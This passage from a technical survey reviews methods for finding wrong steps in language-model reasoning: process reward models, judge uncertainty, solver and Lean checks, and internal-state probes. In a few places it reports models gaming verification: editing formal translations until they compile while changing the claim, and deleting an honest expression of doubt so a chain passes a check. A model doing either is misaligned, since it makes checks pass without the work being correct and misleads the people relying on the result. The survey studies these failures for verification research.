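*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) has 6,216 solutions with a label for every step. GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, and volunteers checked a tenth of the results. The nine categories include circular reasoning, missing conditions, claims that hold only in some other domain, and contradictions between steps. One category tests for false alarms with only correct solutions, reached by different routes. The benchmark also counts redundant steps as failures, even though they don't make a solution wrong. Its score is a weighted combination of the F1 for finding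 wrong steps and the ordinary F1, and people scored 83.8.

The table combines the newest scores, from Zhang and colleagues, with those that Song and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues report for one larger model.

| Judge | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | Process reward model | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPRM-4B (2026) | Process reward model | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 68.2 |
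| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 |

GPRM-14B has the best PRMBench score here, about nine points below the human score. But it scores well below o1-mini on ProcessBench, even though o1-mini is a small reasoning model from 2024 that was not specifically trained as a judge. All the general-purpose models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison date from 2024, so the table understates what a current model could do. The PRMBench score for o1-mini comes from a subset of only 394 solutions.

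The premise method has had mixed results on ProcessBench. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, ran it on the 400 GSM8K solutions with four judge models. Compared with reading the whole solution in one pass, it raised F1 from 62.6 to 68.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, and lowered F1 by about five points for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. These results are less surprising given that ProcessBench gives no credit for labelling propagated errors, where the premise method gained most, and penalises false alarms heavily.

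Wang and colleagues argue that any judge working forwards has a further problem, because an error may show up in a later step than the one that caused it. Their method also checks whether each step can support the next one. Where the two checks disagree, it splits the passage into finer pieces, then rewrites the suspected steps one at a time to see which repair removes the problem. With Qwen2.5-32B, this located 68% of the first errors, against 58% for the premise method. All the methods did less well outside mathematics. On medical reasoning, no combination of method and model located the first error in more than 45% of the faulty chains.

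High scores on these benchmarks also don't carry over to hard proofs. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which are open-ended. Experts spent more than 500 hours annotating the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so all three steps of the faulty chain would count as wrong. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it judged almost everything correct. GPT-5 scored 69.7, or 75.7 when it had to label every step first.

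When gpt-oss-120b judged individual steps, raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its labelling score from 61.5 to 74.6. But for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgements was hardly better than a single one.

Newer models are still far from reliable at checking proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. The rejection rate dropped to 55.1% when the model also had to give the right reason and location for the error, so about a quarter of its correct rejections got the reason or location wrong.

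### How unsure the judge is

Since judges make so many mistakes, it would help to know which verdicts to distrust. Ye and colleagues' method, CoT Entropy, measures the judge's uncertainty about its own verdict. For each step, the judge writes ten critiques at a high sampling temperature, each ending in a "yes" or "no" to the question whether the step has an error. The method averages the probability of each verdict over the critiques and computes the entropy of the result:

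p(error) = average over critiques of P("yes" | critique)

CoT Entropy = −p(error) ln p(error) − p(no error) ln p(no error)

Suppose the judge gives "no error" a probability of 0.9 after eight of the critiques and 0.2 after the other two. The average is 0.76, and its entropy is 0.55, not far below the maximum of 0.69. If the probability were 0.99 after all ten critiques, the entropy would be 0.06. Low entropy means a confident judgment, either that the step is right or that it is wrong.

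Qwen2-Math-72B judged 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 were wrong. CoT Entropy separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. The best alternative, which measures how similar the critiques are in meaning, reached 0.66, and the gap is within the variation between runs. Entropy computed from the tokens of the critiques, without grouping them by verdict, scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

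The judge was weak. It labelled 77% of the steps correctly, but only 11% of the steps were wrong, so marking every step correct would have scored 89%. Its F1 for finding wrong steps was 0.40. Discarding the verdicts with the highest entropy improved the F1 on the rest, though not enough to make the judge good. CoT Entropy did this better than the alternatives at every cut-off tested.

They also split the entropy into the doubt left after each critique and the disagreement between critiques, which are 0.36 and 0.19 in the example above. Disagreement alone predicted wrong verdicts almost as well as the total entropy did. They take this as a sign that most of the detected mistakes come from gaps in the judge's knowledge, not from noisy labels.

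*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gets a similar signal without the repeated sampling. Its process reward model returns a score μ and a second number κ, which is higher when the score is more reliable. The adjusted score is

s = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.9, the adjusted score is 0.885 when κ = 99 and 0.825 when κ = 3, so a high score counts for less when it is uncertain. Ni and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the internal states of the model that wrote the chain.

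### Judges that share the writer's blind spots

A weakness of these methods is that they use language models to check language models. If both learned the same wrong rule from similar text, the judge will approve the mistake every time. CoT Entropy can't detect it, just as semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats in every sample.

*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 300 proof tasks from theoretical computer science, provides some evidence for the objection. It reports that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's proofs competently. It also tests a proof-writing system run on two base models, in which the second model writes eight critiques of the first model's proof. If at most half of the critiques are favorable, the system submits the second model's proof instead. This method solved 71% of the tasks, against 68% for the strongest single model, GPT 5.6 Pro.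 The cross-checking may not explain the whole difference, since the proof-writing system also differs from a single query to a model.

Pandit and colleagues' results are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, as the objection predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and did better on its own, so part of the explanation must be that Gemini's mistakes are hard to spot. Gemini also approved 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, so it seems to have been more lenient with its own work.

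When the three models judged their own solutions, each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly on nearly all the problems. Verifying seems to be easier than solving, so a judge may not need to be as capable as the writer. This has a limit, because the weakest judges in the study passed nearly everything.

Shared blind spots can affect the benchmarks too. GPT-4o planted the errors in PRMBench and o1-preview labelled the steps in Mukherjee and colleagues' dataset, so both datasets may miss errors that these models don't recognise. Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. With the premise method on GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 87% of the steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions that were already wrong.

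A judge can also score well on a task that doesn't require it to find errors. Song and colleagues had process reward models pick the best of eight solutions, which is how many developers use them. Math-Shepherd ranked near the top, with 74.3% of its picks correct, but at the bottom among process reward models on PRMBench, with a score of 47.0. Across models, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting step-level scores alongside final-answer accuracy.

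## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

A language model that judges a step may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. A logic program avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules of inference. First, a translator, almost always a language model, converts the step and its premises into a formal language. The program then works out whether the premises entail the step, refute it or do neither.

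### Putting a step to a solver

A satisfiability solver takes a list of conditions and searches for values that make them all true. It returns "sat" if it finds such values, "unsat" if it can show that none exist, and "unknown" if it stops without an answer. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as the commonly used Z3, also handle arithmetic.

To test whether a step follows, the checker gives the solver the premises together with the negation of the step. If the result is "unsat", the premises can't be true while the step is false, so the step follows. For step 2 of the faulty chain, the input in the standard language SMT-LIB is:

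```
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (not (= (* 3 x) 7)))
(assert (= (/ x (- (* 3 x) 7)) (/ 3 5)))
(assert (not (= (* 5 x) (- (* 9 x) 20))))
(check-sat)
```

Operators come before their arguments, so (* 3 x) means 3x. The solver returns "sat" with x = 21/4, which satisfies the premise but makes 5x equal to 26.25 and 9x − 20 equal to 27.25, so step 2 doesn't follow. The checker then replaces the negated step with the step itself and gets "unsat", because the premise implies 5x = 9x − 21 and so contradicts step 2. If both runs had returned "sat", the premise would neither prove nor rule out the step, in the way that "x is greater than 10" leaves open whether x = 14.

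The second line of the input adds a premise that the chain never states, 3x ≠ 7. SMT-LIB does not specify the value of a division by zero, so without this line the solver could set x = 7/3, treat x/0 as 2/5, and find a false counterexample to the correct chain's step 5x = 6x − 14.

### Checking while the model writes

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs this test during generation. Its prompt makes the model write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation that states any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent"), and the derived fact. Because the model splits its own chain into steps, no separate program has to guess where a step ends.

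GPT-4o-mini translates the three parts into SMT-LIB, and Z3 tests whether the premises and the explanation together entail the derived fact. Each step then gets a reward:

reward = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The verification score is 1 if the derived fact follows from the premises, 0 if the premises refute it or the translation never becomes valid SMT-LIB, and a fixed value in between if the fact is neither proved nor refuted. The fidelity score is 1 if the premises come from the question, the assumptions are acceptable, and all of them can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. The last condition is needed because contradictory premises entail everything, so any derived fact would pass verification.

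The solver can't check whether an assumption is acceptable, so GPT-4o-mini does that as well. It is prompted to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the context. A false assumption that doesn't directly conflict with the context can therefore pass this check, and the solver will then correctly derive a false conclusion from it.

If the reward is at least 0.8 and the chain's average is at least 0.5, the model moves on to the next step. Otherwise it receives a short note about the failure and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the best candidate, so a finished chain can still contain steps that never passed.

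Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks, which range from made-up rule puzzles to tax law. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, without and with the method.

| Model | Right answers | Right answer and every step verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
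| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% |

The gains in the last column are partly built in, because the system that scores the steps also makes the model rewrite them until they pass. Gains in accuracy are a fairer test, and most of them are small. On LogiQA, a reading comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%.

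It's also unclear how much the solver contributes to better answers. On the tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% with the fidelity reward alone, which depends mostly on the language model's judgment, and to 73.2% with the solver's reward alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity alone did slightly better than the solver alone. Much of the gain may come from retrying doubtful steps, whether the solver or the language model flags them.

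### Supplying the unstated premises

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of reasoning after the model has finished it, and focuses mainly on premises that the chain leaves out. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model infers that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also translates the steps into logic, proposes the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With this premise, the solver Z3 confirms the step. A language model can then check whether the source text or common sense supports the premise.

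A step can fail in three ways. It is ungrounded if no suitable premise makes it follow, a contradiction if the accepted statements entail its negation, and untranslatable if the model can't express it in SMT-LIB. The first two are easy to confuse. By the paper's definitions, "Charlie is at most 15" is ungrounded, because the age premise only puts his age at 18 or less, which allows an age of 15 or less but doesn't guarantee it. The paper describes the step as a contradiction of that premise.

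| Questions | Right answers, all chains | Chains that passed | Right answers among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

On the rule puzzles, a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right. It is weak evidence on the biomedical questions, because only about 86 of the 340 chains passed and the advantage amounts to two or three answers. The main limitation is the low pass rates, which would fall to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% without the search for unstated premises. When the model saw why its chain had failed and revised it, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy barely changed.

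### Proving steps in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid, and a large library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and known results. Lean can express far more mathematics than an SMT solver can handle, but someone has to find the proof, and today that is often a language model trained for the task. Step 2 becomes:

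```
theorem step2 (x : ℝ) (h : x / (3*x - 7) = 3/5) :
  5*x = 9*x - 20
```

Here h is the premise, and the last line is the claim to prove. No proof exists, but a failed search doesn't show this, because the prover may simply not be good enough. To reject the step, the checker needs a proof of the opposite claim, that h implies 5x ≠ 9x − 20. (Lean defines x/0 as 0, so h already rules out 3x = 7.)

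*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each step into a formal statement and gives DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step is labelled as proved, not proved, not translated, or not in need of a check. The prover can fail on a correct step, so *Safe* doesn't reject unproved steps. A small neural network turns the sequence of outcomes into one score for the chain, which *Safe* combines with the score from a process reward model.

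Of 43,652 steps from solutions to MATH problems, 30,809 (71%) became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those, or 57% of all steps. A proof was only a weak sign that the final answer was right. Proved steps came from chains with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps the prover failed to prove.

The group then used the scores to pick the best of five solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 49.1% with a single solution, 55.1% with the Lean score, 58.1% with the best process reward model and 60.0% with both. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76.9%, 78.9%, 79.8% and 80.4%. The Lean check needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls per step as a process reward model, which is a lot for the one or two points gained by adding it.

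A strong prover can also hide a mistake. If a proof goes from a to b and then to c, and b is wrong, the prover may find its own route from a to c. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks each step into smaller inferences and has a language model pick out the suspicious ones. It then looks for a proof of each claim or of its negation, and treats a timeout as inconclusive. With GPT-5.4, this method correctly accepted the proof or found its first wrong step for 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 just read them. On 200 university-level proofs the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, so the mistakes may be easier to find than those of current models.

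### When the translation is wrong

A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the original sentence. If a step in the chain wrongly has 9x − 20 and the translator writes the correct 9x − 21, Lean will accept the proof even though the original step is false. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that Lean would also accept "there are infinitely many primes" as a translation of "there are infinitely many odd numbers".

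A checker can also reject a correct step because of a wrong translation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks students' proofs in Lean and shows them each step translated back into ordinary language, so they can spot translation errors.

Several groups have measured how often translations go wrong. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the Lean statements in Safe as poor matches for the steps they translated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of translations in a pilot on graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning. In one example, "the function attains its maximum" became "for every point there is some point with a value at least as high", which is trivially true because a point can be compared with itself.

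*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) reports the most thorough measurement, using 227 statements from university textbooks. With search tools and Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors, or 24% of all the statements. These rates may not carry over to steps in a reasoning chain, which differ from theorem statements.

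Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from statements the judges rejected. A model that edits until the code compiles can easily change the claim. For example, one theorem concerns a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, and concludes that the set contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition of the translation. That set doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the translation is false.

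Newer models seem to translate much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found only one real error among Astra's and three among Opus's. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first pass of that review, including on its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, LogicTrack and Safe would probably make fewer translation errors with a current model in place of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o.

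Other remedies check the translation itself. FaithSieve has a language model score how well the Lean statement preserves the original:

faithfulness = √(premises preserved × conclusion preserved) × overall match

If the translation keeps one of two premises, has the right conclusion and gets 0.9 for the overall match, the score is √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9 = 0.64. Statements below a threshold go back for revision, and if they still fail, their proofs don't count as evidence. Relaxing this filter lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the olympiad-style proofs from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly worse than without Lean. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost only about three points and still did far better than by reading alone.

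The filter itself relies on a language model's judgment. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds two mechanical tests: whether the statement holds for actual numbers, and whether it is true only because its conditions can never all hold. These tests caught mistakes that every language-model judge had missed, but they work only for some theorems. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes methods that produce several translations and compare them with a solver. If two aren't equivalent, the solver gives a case where they differ, and a language model decides which one fits the sentence. The survey still describes checking meaning as an open challenge.

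Separating translation from proof also helps, because the model then can't distort the statement to make the proof easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests a set-up in which one model call only translates and a second proves the translated statement without changing it.

### Steps that resist translation

Some steps are hard to translate into a formal language. Liu and colleagues found that geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean. In VeriCoT, a tax-law chain failed the check because one step included the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's subset of SMT-LIB can't express possibility. The answer didn't depend on that step, so the model deleted it and the chain passed. Such revisions make a chain easier to verify, but they can also remove an honest expression of doubt.

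Everyday and scientific claims cause a subtler problem, because they often have exceptions, while the "if … then" of logic allows none. One of the biomedical chains in VeriCoT concluded that some cell membrane channels can carry large drug molecules. The check reported a contradiction, because the source gives the channels a limit of 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and the system had added the premise that all such drug molecules are heavier. VeriCoT counts this as a flaw that the method caught. But the source also cites the delivery of large molecules through the same kind of channel as evidence that the chain's conclusion is possible, so the translation into logic may have turned a rough limit into a strict law.

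Causal claims have the same difficulty. "The road is wet, so it rained" follows only if every wet road has been rained on, which is false. The true rule, that wet roads usually mean rain, doesn't entail the conclusion. A solver-based checker must therefore accept a false premise or reject a reasonable step. A score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the premises support the step suits such claims better.

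## How uncertain a single step is

Judges, solvers and proof assistants check a step from its text. The model that wrote the step also provides evidence, because it computes a probability for every token and many internal values. Researchers try to turn these into a step confidence score.

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence as a number after each step, but this hardly works. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested it on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 models. The AUROC for telling sound steps from wrong ones was between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.58. The step's position in the chain did better, at 0.69 to 0.74, partly because the study counted every step after a chain went off track as wrong, so the wrong steps were mostly late ones.

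### The probability of the tokens

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but the user needs access to them. *STEP* (2026) scores each step from next-token probabilities, so it works with open models but not with black-box interfaces.

The estimated uncertainty of a step depends on how its token probabilities are combined into one number. Suppose step 1 of the faulty chain has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and the miscopied "3" with probability 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.88, which looks safe, but the minimum is 0.3, which flags the miscopied token. *GUT* (2026) averages over short windows of neighbouring tokens, because an average over the whole step misses uncertainty confined to a few tokens.

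A token can also have a low probability because the same statement can be worded in several ways. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example in which a Llama model tracks football players who swap positions. The model began its last sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.25. "After" had 0.22 and "Now" had 0.17, and all three openings led to the same statement about where Claire plays. Earlier, the model had wrongly written that Claire was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.77 and the correct word, "right", 0.22. The harmless "At" therefore looks far more doubtful than the error if judged by token probability.

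Ni and colleagues measured how well such scores identify wrong steps in chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for eight datasets, three on mathematics, three on planning and two on general questions. Token probability reached an average PR-AUC of 0.326, compared with 0.278 for random scores. On calendar scheduling, it did no better than random scores.

The probabilities a model gives its steps may also become less well calibrated as a chain goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The study had no labels for single steps, so it compared each step's probability with whether the final answer was right. This means it treated a correct step as wrong if the chain ended in a wrong answer.

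### Sampling the step again

The next method is to go back to the start of a step, have the model write it several times and measure how much the versions differ in meaning. This applies semantic entropy to a step instead of an answer. It doesn't require token probabilities if one counts how many versions share each meaning, but one must be able to restart the model in the middle of a chain.

Ni and colleagues sampled ten alternatives for every step. The semantic entropy of these samples had an average PR-AUC of 0.324, no better than the token probabilities of a single chain.

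One likely reason is that alternatives can differ in meaning even when none is doubtful. At step 2 of the running example, one sample might cross-multiply and another might turn both fractions upside down. Both moves are valid, but they count as disagreement. At step 3, nearly every sample will be x = 5, and semantic entropy misses errors that every sample repeats.

### Small changes to the input

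Wen and colleagues keep the text fixed and slightly change its embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into before its layers process them. If a tiny change to the earlier embeddings noticeably changes a token's probability, the model's choice of that token was unstable.

They tried two kinds of disturbance. The first adds random noise to all the embeddings, 20 times over, and scores each token by

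score = variance of ln P(token | disturbed text before it)

The second is adversarial. It computes the direction in which each embedding would have to move to make the whole response less likely, moves every embedding slightly that way, and scores each token by the drop in its log-probability:

score = ln P(token | text before it) − ln P(token | disturbed text before it)

In both cases a token depends only on what precedes it, so a single pass through the model scores every token in the response. A step's score is the highest score among its tokens.

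In the football example, a small disturbance lowered the probability of the wrong word "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. The probability of "At" barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.248, because "At" does not depend on what the model has worked out about the earlier swaps, as "left" does.

To test the scores, the group collected 300 faulty responses from each of three small open-weight models on each of two tasks, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and people who checked 180 of the labels agreed with 93.9% of them. The table gives the share of responses in which the first wrong step was among the most uncertain 10% or 20% of steps. The ranges cover the six combinations of model and task. Flagging steps at random would catch the first wrong step in roughly 10% and 20% of responses.

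| Signal | Found in the top 10% | Found in the top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest token probability | 15–27% | 28–50% |
| Agreement with other sampled responses | 15–31% | 21–44% |
| Changes to the model's weights | 25–29% | 42–48% |
| Random changes to embeddings | 28–40% | 46–55% |
| Adversarial changes to embeddings | 34–45% | 50–59% |

The adversarial version is clearly the best at the 10% cut-off, but it still misses the first wrong step more often than not. On graduate-level science questions with the stronger gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, it found 32% and 36% of first wrong steps in the top 10%, compared with 21% and 23% for token probability. Each figure comes from only 100 responses.

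The method also picks out steps that are correct but could easily have gone wrong. Wen and colleagues chose questions on which the model's answers varied, took responses with no wrong steps, and regenerated each flagged step ten times. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the riskiest step in the adversarial method's top 10% went wrong in 31% of regenerations on average, compared with 22% for the riskiest step in token probability's top 10%.

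It is much weaker on factual errors. When the models wrote biographies of celebrities, its AUROC for finding false claims was 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for repeated sampling. This makes sense if a wrong birth year comes from the model's memory and depends little on the text before it.

The adversarial version takes 0.28 seconds for a response that takes 12.79 seconds to generate. But it needs the model's embeddings and gradients, which rules out closed models. The scores only rank the steps within one response. A score of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of error, so the scores can't serve as step confidences without further calibration.

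### Uncertainty heads

A fourth source is the model's internal states, which researchers usually read with a small trained classifier. Ni and colleagues call theirs an uncertainty head. It sits on top of the language model, whose own parameters stay fixed, and works as follows:

1. For each token in a step, it takes the attention weights on the one to three tokens before it, which measure how much the model drew on them. It also takes the logits, or raw scores, of the likeliest candidates for that position.
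2. A linear layer reduces these numbers to a shorter vector, and a small transformer layer combines information across the tokens of the step.
3. The head averages the resulting vectors over the step.
4. Two more layers turn the average into a score for the step.

The head has 9.8 million parameters, while process reward models typically have between 1.5 and 8 billion. For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three chains for each of 10,800 mathematics problems, and either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B then labelled every step. The group calls labelling by Qwen3-8B self-supervised, but the labelling prompt includes the reference answer in both cases, so training still depends on outside information.

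*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, adds a variant that reads the hidden states (the vectors passed from one layer to the next) from all layers. The table combines the average PR-AUC from both papers for finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
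| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Token probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| Head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Hidden states, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Hidden states, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

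The original self-labelled head roughly matches a process reward model some 750 times its size. Although it trained only on mathematics, it is behind on mathematics and ahead on the three planning tasks, where it beat the best process reward model by 0.02 to 0.03. On science questions, a different process reward model beat it by 0.518 to 0.404. The hidden-state version widened the lead on planning and reached 0.553 on the science questions.

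DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test data. Its labels matched people's on 99% of the steps in science questions and 91% to 96% in planning, but on only 87% in university-level proofs. The proof scores (0.26 for the self-labelled head, 0.31 for the best process reward model) are hard to interpret because DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with people on 13% of proof steps, and only about 18% of those steps counted as wrong in the first place. However, the self-labelled heads did as well as those trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, so the heads aren't simply imitating the judge that grades them.

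In these tests, a prompt made the model put each step on its own line. Reasoning models write long, loose chains instead, so the group also trained probes on two Qwen3 models in their normal thinking mode, treating each sentence as a step and using gpt-oss-120b to label the steps. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the probe averaged 0.447 and the best process reward model 0.427. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe averaged 0.585 and the best process reward model 0.613. These results are less favourable than the one for Qwen3-8B, and they come from the setting closest to how people use reasoning models.

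Long chains may also make internal states harder to read. According to *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), hidden states depend heavily on all the text so far, so simply adding up the states of a step's tokens makes later steps hard to tell apart. Ni and colleagues saw only a slight decline with length, but they tested only chains of up to 16 steps.

Ni and colleagues tested where in a step the signal is by replacing the features of one token at a time with an average and measuring how much the score changed. The last token mattered most in about 40% of steps, and in 27% the most important token was a full stop. "Wait", which often opens a self-correction, was the most important token in 2.5%. The model's internal confidence therefore seems to settle as a step ends.

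The probe also takes little compute. It scored the steps of 500 mathematics solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, compared with 34 to 37 seconds for the two strongest process reward models, and the hidden-state version trains in about four GPU-hours. A developer can run the probe first and pass only the doubtful steps to a process reward model. On MATH, this matched the process reward model's score with 56% fewer calls to it. The main drawback is that a probe works only for the model it was trained on, whereas a process reward model can score text from any model.

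### A map of the model's computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, look at how Llama 3.1 8B computed a step, hoping to explain errors as well as detect them.

First, they replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to reproduce that part's output using 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active for any token. Because so few are active, researchers can often work out what an individual feature stands for, such as multiplication. Next, they traced back from the end of each step to find which input tokens and features influenced the next prediction, and how strongly. This produced an attribution graph, a network of tokens and features with weighted links.

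The method keeps the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of the influence and reduces it to summary numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they connect. A conventional classifier learns from these numbers whether a step is right or wrong. The AUROC on three tasks was:

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | Best other method | Graph classifier |
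| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The other methods in the comparison used token probabilities or simple readings of the hidden states, and none was a process reward model. The result on arithmetic is impressive, but on GSM8K the classifier would be of little practical use, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it had to flag 80% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would flag about 63 wrong steps and about 740 correct ones.

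The patterns that mark an error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.55 on arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy on arithmetic and GSM8K, but less on the true/false expressions.

The labels are again a weak point. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the steps, and on a sample of about 700 steps from the two artificial tasks it agreed with people 84% of the time. Most disagreements, including those among the people, were about steps after a first mistake. The group therefore cut off every chain at its first wrong step, so the data contain no propagated errors. For the artificial tasks, they also kept only the labels that a program confirmed.

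Unlike the other work, this graph can suggest a repair. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, which ignores the brackets. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues used the graph to find a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they fixed an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two hand-picked cases don't show how often this would succeed, and they consider the method too computationally demanding for everyday checking.

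### Letting confidence choose the next step

Step scores can also guide the model while it writes a chain. A program has the model write several versions of the next step, keeps the one with the best score and continues from there.

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, score the versions by self-certainty. This measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

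self-certainty of a token = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the sum runs over all of them. With only two possible tokens, a 0.5/0.5 split scores 0, a 0.7/0.3 split scores 0.09 and a 0.99/0.01 split scores 1.61. The score of a step is the average over its tokens. In a real vocabulary, every token has the same small weight in the sum, so whether two words are nearly tied barely affects the score if the model gives all the others very low probability. Self-certainty may therefore not react to the miscopied fraction in the running example.

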